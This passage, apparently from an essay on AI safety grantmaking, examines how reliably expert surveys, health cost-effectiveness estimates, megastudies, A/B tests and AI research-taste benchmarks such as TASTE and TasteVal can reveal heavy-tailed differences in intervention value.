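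Experts in both surveys judged confidential computing valuable but hard. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, it scored 4.57 on importance and 3.43 on tractability, one of the larger gaps on the list. Agreement between two groups using different scales is better evidence than either score alone, although security specialists may share the same assumptions.

### How much one rating can matter

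Gekker and colleagues also measured how much the experts disagreed about importance. On the original scale, the standard deviation of a project's scores ranged from 0.50 to 1.34 and averaged 0.89, against a possible maximum of 2. The disagreement looks moderate on that scale but very large on the converted one, where the deterrence strategy has an average of 46.89 and a standard deviation of 47.63. The researchers decided that such numbers would confuse readers, so their main tables show disagreement as shades of pink.

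The deterrence strategy ranked first, with an average of 46.89. Experts could skip projects, and this average is possible on the scale used only if nine people rated the strategy, giving it four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and one 2. If one of the 5s had been a 4, the average would have been 36.89 and the strategy would have ranked seventh.

The resource hub's result depends even more on one expert's score. Its published figures fit only one set of twelve scores: one 5, one 4, five 3s, four 2s and one 1. These add up to 105 on the converted scale, and the 5 accounts for 100 of that. If that expert had given a 4, the hub's importance would have been 1.25 instead of 8.75 and its cost-effectiveness would have been 0.33. The hub, rated the most cost-effective project in AI security, would then not have made the top ten.

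This happens when a few people use a scale with tenfold steps and the researchers take an ordinary average. The highest scores then dominate the result, which Gekker and colleagues list as a limitation. An average on the original scale would be much more stable, but it would treat the step from 4 to 5 as the same size as the step from 2 to 3. If some projects are far more important than others, the unstable average is closer to what a funder wants to know, and adding raters would make it more stable.

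The same rough calculation suggests that the importance scores are weak evidence of which projects are better. Gekker and colleagues give full figures for 20 projects, whose average scores have a variance of about 148. If all fourteen experts had scored every project and made independent errors, the error variance would be about 117, or 79% of the total. Skipped questions raise that share, but mostly the same people scored every project, so their general optimism partly cancels out when projects are compared, which lowers it. The 20 projects are the ones that did best on one measure or the other, so the full list of 68 may vary more.

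The effort scores deserve at least as much scrutiny, because they come from only seven people and probably account for most of the range in cost-effectiveness. The researchers say the count of existing efforts had the least influence of the three inputs. The paper also discloses a conflict of interest. Irregular, which helped design the exercise, sells red-teaming and audits, and standards for those two services rank second and third on cost-effectiveness. RAND asked independent reviewers to look for resulting bias.

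### Raters who choose what to rate

Respondents in the survey of 105 areas rated only fields they knew. This helps avoid uninformed ratings, since a specialist in computer hardware may have no idea whether circuit analysis is useful. But it also gives each area a different panel, so comparing two areas partly means comparing two groups of people.

The study of 272 experts and 24 AI risks mentioned earlier gives some idea of how much this matters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), experts rated the severity of risks within their own expertise, and then all of them picked their top three concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came near the top both times, as did the concentration of power. But overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked 20th on severity and 8th as a concern. Severity and concern aren't quite the same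 thing, so the change of panel explains only part of this gap, perhaps a small part.

In other ways, this study is better designed to find extremes. Each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. Each person spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm instead of choosing one score, so they could say that a risk was probably minor but might be catastrophic. But the top level begins at one million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so an expert who expects one million deaths and one who expects extinction would put their points in the same place. The five most severe risks all average between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5.

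Saeri and colleagues asked experts how likely each catastrophe would be by 2030 if governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to prevent it. This was the closest the study came to asking which interventions would work. With those efforts, the experts' estimates fell by 8 to 10 percentage points for dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, and misaligned AI. The reductions are similar, but the experts may have imagined quite different policies, and the costs of those policies are unknown, so a funder can't use the figures to work out how much good a dollar would do.

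Documents that aim at consensus are even less useful for this purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) went through several rounds of feedback from dozens of researchers so that it would reflect points of broad agreement. That is a sensible way to write a shared agenda, but it removes the disagreement needed to separate error from real differences.

### A question that could find a heavy tail

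To find out whether specialists believe in a heavy tail, a survey would have to let them give very large answers. For example:

*One funder spends $10 million on oversight of AI agents, and another spends $10 million on feature and circuit analysis. Averaging over everything you think could happen, how many times as much would the first reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity?*

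Respondents could write 0.01, 3 or 5,000, or separately indicate that one of the areas would achieve nothing or do harm. The question fixes the budget and the outcome, so people can't disagree merely because they picture different amounts of progress. It also asks for an expected value, which Sempere's grant experiment may not have made clear. Every answer has the same meaning, and the researchers could average the logarithms so that one enormous answer didn't dominate the average.

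All respondents should compare the same areas with the same reference area, which takes 19 comparisons for twenty areas. Each respondent in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues answered two questions on each of about ten areas, so the number of questions would be similar, though ratios are harder to judge than agreement.

Having all 53 people answer would greatly reduce the noise. On the assumptions used above, a single importance rating in that survey has a reliability of about 0.08 to 0.21. If ratio answers were equally reliable, their average would have a reliability of 0.83 to 0.93. The answers might well be less reliable, because many people would be rating areas outside their expertise. But even if a single answer had a reliability of only 0.04, half the lower figure, the average would reach about 0.7. That is more reliable than a panel of five or six specialists, unless the non-specialists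 all make the same mistakes.

The survey should also repeat a few comparisons some weeks later and ask respondents to compare some areas directly with each other, not only with the reference area. In Sempere's experiment, one participant's direct comparison of two grants gave a very different ratio from chains of smaller comparisons between them. If that happened across a whole survey, the apparent tail would depend on which pairs the researchers asked about.

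## Where results could be checked, how much of the predicted spread was real?

A survey would only show what specialists believe, even if it let them answer "5,000 times". Testing whether a gap that large exists requires comparing predictions with results. Nobody can do that yet for preventing an AI catastrophe, but people have done it for health programmes, gym rewards, political messages, changes to a search engine and experiments in AI research.

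Ideally, each comparison would show how widely the predictions varied, how widely the true effects varied after subtracting noise, and how well the predictions ranked the options. Few fields have all three figures. Forecasters who do well on one may do poorly on another, since they can rank the options correctly while exaggerating the gaps between them.

### Bednets and deworming

The charity Giving What We Can began recommending health programmes in 2009, starting with the interventions at the top of the 2006 list that Ord had used. According to 80,000 Hours, the estimates for two of them changed after years of scrutiny by GiveWell.

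| | Bednets | Deworming |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 estimate, DALYs averted per $1,000 | 90 | 333 |
| Place on the 2006 list | 8th | Among the very best |
| Estimate in 2022 | About 6 | Similar to bednets |

The later bednet figure uses GiveWell's estimate that nets could save a life for under $5,000 in some countries, and counts each life as 30 DALYs. Todd says the estimate for deworming fell by about a factor of ten, but his own figures show a drop from 333 to 6, a factor of about 55. Giving What We Can's *A discussion of the data on cost-effectiveness comparisons* says GiveWell thought the 2006 figure for deworming was wrong by a factor of 100. The old and new figures also measure different benefits. GiveWell now thinks deworming most likely does little, but has a small chance of greatly increasing people's incomes later in life.

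The 2006 list worked well as a shortlist. GiveWell still recommended a bednet charity more than ten years later. It dropped deworming from its top charities when it began to require more robust evidence, but still thought deworming was a good bet on average. The order at the top didn't last, because deworming's 3.7-fold lead over bednets disappeared.

It is harder to say how much of the gap between these programmes and ordinary ones was real. The revised bednet figure of 6 is barely above the original median of 5. If that median was right, about 94% of the bednets' lead, measured in orders of magnitude, has disappeared. But the median may have been inflated by the same factor, in which case the ratios between programmes haven't changed. Two revisions aren't enough to tell which is true, especially as both interventions started near the top, where estimates tend to fall through regression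 to the mean. Some of the fall may also reflect a real change, because donors had already funded some of the best opportunities by 2022.

The best evidence that a large gap remains is GiveWell's estimate, cited by Giving What We Can, that its top charities are at least ten times as cost-effective as giving poor people cash. Both sides of this comparison are still estimates, but people have checked them for years.

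Health funders can also see some of the differences before they spend anything. The death rate from malaria in Burkina Faso is about five times the rate in Kenya and 50 times the rate in India, so the same net prevents far more deaths in Burkina Faso than in the other two. AI safety funders can't use counts of past AI catastrophes to see where the next one is most likely.

### From one study to the next

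The bednet and deworming revisions mix calculation errors with changes in what charities were doing. The economist Eva Vivalt examined the narrower question of how far one study's result lies from the results of similar studies. She founded AidGrade, a non-profit that had collected about 600 papers on 20 types of development programme. In *Measuring the impact of interventions*, she compared studies of the same programme and outcome, such as the effect of school meals on test scores.

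Study results differed from their group's average by about 80% on average, with a median difference of a little under 50%. So if school meals raised scores by 10 points on average, nearly half the studies would typically have found less than 5 points or more than 15. Vivalt's later figures, quoted by 80,000 Hours, are worse. The median prediction missed the next study's result by 99%, and the average error was 0.18 standard deviations, larger than the average effect of 0.12.

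Sampling error explains part of this. A study's confidence interval overlapped with about three quarters of the others in its group. When Vivalt predicted each study's result from the other studies, a predicted difference of 1 point went with an actual difference of 0.6 to 0.7 points, after correcting for noise in the predictions. But individual results were so scattered that the predictions explained little of the variation.

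An error of 100%, such as expecting 10 and getting 20, is a factor of two, which is small compared with the gaps in Ord's data. Errors of that size can easily reverse the order of two similar programmes, or make a useless one look harmful, but they can't explain why one programme looks 1,000 times as good as another that also works.

Todd reports that effect sizes in AidGrade's data roughly follow a bell curve, so they don't span orders of magnitude. Cost-effectiveness varies much more, because it also depends on how much each outcome matters and what the programme costs. For example, curing a fifth of people of the common cold counts as the same effect size as curing a fifth of them of cancer. Programme costs often differ by orders of magnitude and are only weakly related to effects.

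Large gaps in cost-effectiveness between health interventions are more believable because prices are easy to check. The guide dog and the eye surgery, for example, differ mainly in price. An AI safety funder knows what a grant costs, but not what it costs to lower the risk of catastrophe by a given amount.

Vivalt also found that programmes run by academics or charities tended to have larger effects than those run by governments. A safety technique might similarly achieve less when an AI company applies it than when its inventors test it.

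### Forecasting which ideas will work

Separate trials are hard to compare because their participants, measures and time periods differ. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) recommends large field experiments that test many treatments at once on the same population with the same objective measure.

Milkman and colleagues published one such study in 2021, with 61,293 members of a gym chain. According to the review *Megastudies*, 30 scientists in small independent teams designed more than 50 programmes to encourage exercise. The best programme offered small rewards for coming back after a missed workout. It raised weekly visits by up to 27%, according to *A Crowdsourced Megastudy of 12 Digital Single-Session Interventions for Depression*.

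That 27% probably overstates how well the best programme worked. Even if all the programmes had worked equally well, the best of about 50 would typically have looked more than two standard errors better than average. Detecting small differences takes very large samples. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* reports that Milkman's group used 689,693 pharmacy customers to compare 22 text messages about flu shots. The most effective approaches included telling customers that a flu shot was "waiting" for them and sending more than one reminder.

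For *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople forecast how well seven messages would encourage Republicans and Democrats to wear masks. Their forecasts correlated with the results, and the academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople. But all three groups overestimated the effects, and their forecasts were less accurate for Democrats, partly because the messages had no effect on Democrats.

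*Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) compared political professionals with members of the public. The professionals did no better than the public at predicting the effects of 172 campaign messages on 21 issues, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). The public may have had some skill, so the professionals weren't necessarily guessing at random. But the result means that years of work in a field, and other people's willingness to pay for someone's advice, are weak evidence that the person can predict what will work best. AI safety grantmakers also can't run a quick experiment to find out how well they chose.

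A fair check also has to include failures. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) used the complete archive of a testing platform, with 617 advertisements from 51 campaigns and over 500,000 respondents, so publication bias couldn't exclude the advertisements that failed. The equivalent in AI safety would be a list of every grant a funder had made, with the same measure of success for each.

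Sometimes even the best interventions do little good. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* tested interventions in 63 countries. Their average effects on beliefs and support for climate policy ranged from effectively zero to very small, and their effects on tree planting ranged from near zero to negative. Telling people what others really think about climate change didn't alter their beliefs and reduced tree planting. When effects are this small, the best intervention can be 100 times as effective as the average and still achieve almost nothing.

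Forecasts may run high because people imagine the treatment working as intended. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, suggest starting with that effect, X, and then lowering it. First you halve it, because effects in practice might range from nothing to X. Then you allow for the people whom the treatment doesn't affect at all:

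average effect = 0.5 × X × (1 − share of people unaffected)

By default, the researchers assume that direct interventions in medicine and social science have no effect on half of people, which gives X/4. In marketing, where most people ignore the message, they assume 90% are unaffected, which gives X/20. These are rules of thumb, and the researchers have only tried versions of the method with three people who were planning studies.

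The same reasoning applies to safety research that AI companies may ignore. Suppose two agendas would be equally valuable if companies used all their results, but companies will probably use half of the results from one and a tenth of those from the other. The first is then five times as valuable. If companies are equally likely to ignore results from either agenda, accounting for this lowers both values by the same proportion and doesn't change their ratio.

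### A heavy tail that was real

Large internet companies run thousands of A/B tests, in which some users see a changed version of a product and others see the old one. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) explains how a company can apply empirical Bayes, the method described earlier for schools, to all its tests.

In a later paper, *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (2020), Azevedo's group studied tests of changes to Microsoft's search engine, Bing. After allowing for noise, they found "extremely fat tails" in the true quality of the changes, according to the abstract quoted in *The inequality of A/B testing*. Most of the available gains therefore came from a few exceptional changes.

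This pattern is strong evidence of real differences, because noise is unlikely to produce it. As in health trials, each test averages over many people, so its error is close to normally distributed and essentially never reaches ten standard deviations. A software bug could still produce a spurious giant result.

The shape of the tail affects how a company should run its tests. Suppose it has 100 ideas and a million users. If it tests each idea on 10,000 users, every estimate has an error of 10 units. If it tests one idea on everyone, the error is 1 unit. When most ideas make the product slightly worse and the best add only 2 or 3 units, the company can't identify the good ones with small tests, so it should use all its users on one idea. But if one idea in 1,000 adds 500 units, a small test is enough to detect it, and testing 100 ideas gives the company about a 10% chance of finding one,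 compared with 0.1% for testing a single idea.

*Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) describes Azevedo's general result similarly. A company should divide its users equally among many tests if the tails are heavy enough, but put them all into one test if the tails are light and it has few enough users.

The Bing result doesn't show that anyone could pick the best changes in advance. The abstract describes the large successes as "rare and unpredictable". If they are unpredictable, the changes differ enormously in realised value but hardly at all in expected value before the tests, like the tickets in Todd's lottery. Microsoft can still profit from the differences because it can test changes cheaply and keep the ones that work.

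An AI safety funder might likewise make many small grants and expand the ones that succeed. But a small grant can show that a method works in a laboratory without showing that it would prevent a catastrophe. The strategy therefore depends on how well laboratory success predicts success at preventing catastrophes. It could also favour agendas with quick, visible results over more important ones.

### Rating AI safety proposals

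AI safety funders mostly choose between research proposals. In the study of Norwegian grant review described earlier, a single reviewer's score had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, reports a similar test in AI safety. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5. An AI model wrote the proposals, using questions based mostly on real ones.

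Four researchers scored each proposal on their own, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To test a researcher's preference between two proposals, Baig and colleagues compared it with the preferences of the other pair, who hadn't taken part in that discussion. The table shows how often the preferences matched when both proposals answered the same question.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
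|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time. If scores follow a bell curve, 53% agreement implies that a single rating has a reliability of about 0.09, so the spread in these scores was mostly noise. That reliability is about as low as in the invented example of twenty agendas with small true differences. With 370 comparisons, 53% isn't clearly different from chance.

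Overall, discussion didn't make people agree more with outsiders. Sempere's grant experiment had no separate group with which to check this.

Agreement was higher (68% in the table) when a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion. That implies a reliability of about 0.54, but the 68% is based on only 65 comparisons and could easily be 10 percentage points too high or too low. When the confident researcher's scores also differed by at least two points, agreement rose to 83%, though fewer than 20 comparisons met both conditions. So the researchers could recognise some clear differences and had some idea which ones those were, but they were strongly confident in less than a fifth of the comparisons.

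Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions to find out why people disagreed. In 17% of cases, someone had misread the proposal, and in another 9%, someone didn't know about relevant earlier work. More careful reading could fix many of these. But 23% of cases came from different beliefs about how AI or a technique would behave, and 21% came from different ways of weighing importance, tractability and novelty. Results could eventually settle the disagreements about behavior, but they can't settle the ones about weighing unless people first agree on what counts as success.

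The low agreement may make real grantmaking look harder than it is. One AI system wrote all the proposals and had already filtered out weaker ones, so the rest may have been similar in quality. Proposals from human applicants probably vary more. But the study measured agreement, not results, so even the confident researchers could have made the same mistakes.

### Choosing experiments in AI research

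Some AI research produces a final score. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) includes eight open-ended problems, such as choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each researcher, human or AI, had 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip. The researcher decided which experiments to run and what to conclude, while a separate AI model wrote the code, which removed most of the effect of programming skill.

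There were 24 human experts, with at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt on each problem served as the baseline. The AI models had six attempts at each problem. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared them with the baseline in two ways:

| Researcher | Computing efficiency | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Best human attempts | 1.00 | 1.00 |
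| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

A computing efficiency of 2 means matching the baseline's score in half the computing time. Opus 5.5's computing efficiency is about 85 times GPT-4's, but its final score is only about five times as high.

The two ratios differ because improvements get harder to find as a project goes on. The human baseline needed only about 7% of o1's computing time to match o1's final score, and then had the rest of its own time to go further. A company with a fixed target and a deadline cares about the 85-fold difference, while a funder who wants as much progress as possible from a fixed budget cares more about the fivefold one. Someone who calls one safety agenda 100 times as good as another should therefore say which kind of comparison they mean.

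The repeated attempts show that the large differences are real. The 95% interval for GPT-4's computing efficiency is 0.01 to 0.08, and Opus 5.5's is 1.15 to 4.37. But these models came out three years apart. The intervals for the four best models overlap heavily, but their errors are correlated, so the ranking may be more reliable than the overlap suggests. Efficiency often differed by orders of magnitude between problems, so a model's lead on one problem may be a poor predictor of its lead on another.

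The human experts also varied a lot, but each made only one attempt, so we can't tell how much of the variation was skill. Using the best human attempt as the baseline includes any good luck it had, which biases the comparison somewhat against the AI models.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested prediction directly. They asked AI models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from the descriptions and the earlier results in the same project. Assuming each score would equal the previous one gave an average error of 0.61, where 1 is the typical change from one experiment to the next. Even a perfect forecaster would have had an error of at least 0.21, because repeating an experiment gives a slightly different score. The models have closed about half the gap between those two figures. That shows real skill, but the models forecast only the next step of a project whose earlier results they could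 see, while a grantmaker has to predict the value of a whole project before it begins.

AI safety researchers often have no score to guide them. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much this matters by hiding the scoring method on four of the problems. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop was statistically significant, because four problems are too few. But Opus 5.0 was still about 9.5 times as efficient as Opus 4.5, compared with 8 times when the scoring method was visible. This is encouraging for AI safety, because it suggests that better researchers can still do better work when they can't see the score. However, the models did have a description of the problem, and the organisers could check the results against a hidden score.

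The projects may also have been too small to reveal a heavy tail, because a breakthrough worth more than all the other work combined might need more than 40 hours on one chip. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI model to classify 540 of the AI models' final submissions and all the human ones. Most were adjustments or combinations of known methods, and none contained a newly invented component.

TasteVal also gave everyone the same problems, but a funder's main decision is which problems to pay for. Choosing problems may be a separate skill. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that, in political science, the newest AI models designed better studies than those in a leading researcher's published work but mostly failed to choose better questions. A similar test for AI safety funders would need a way to tell, years later, which questions had been worth asking.
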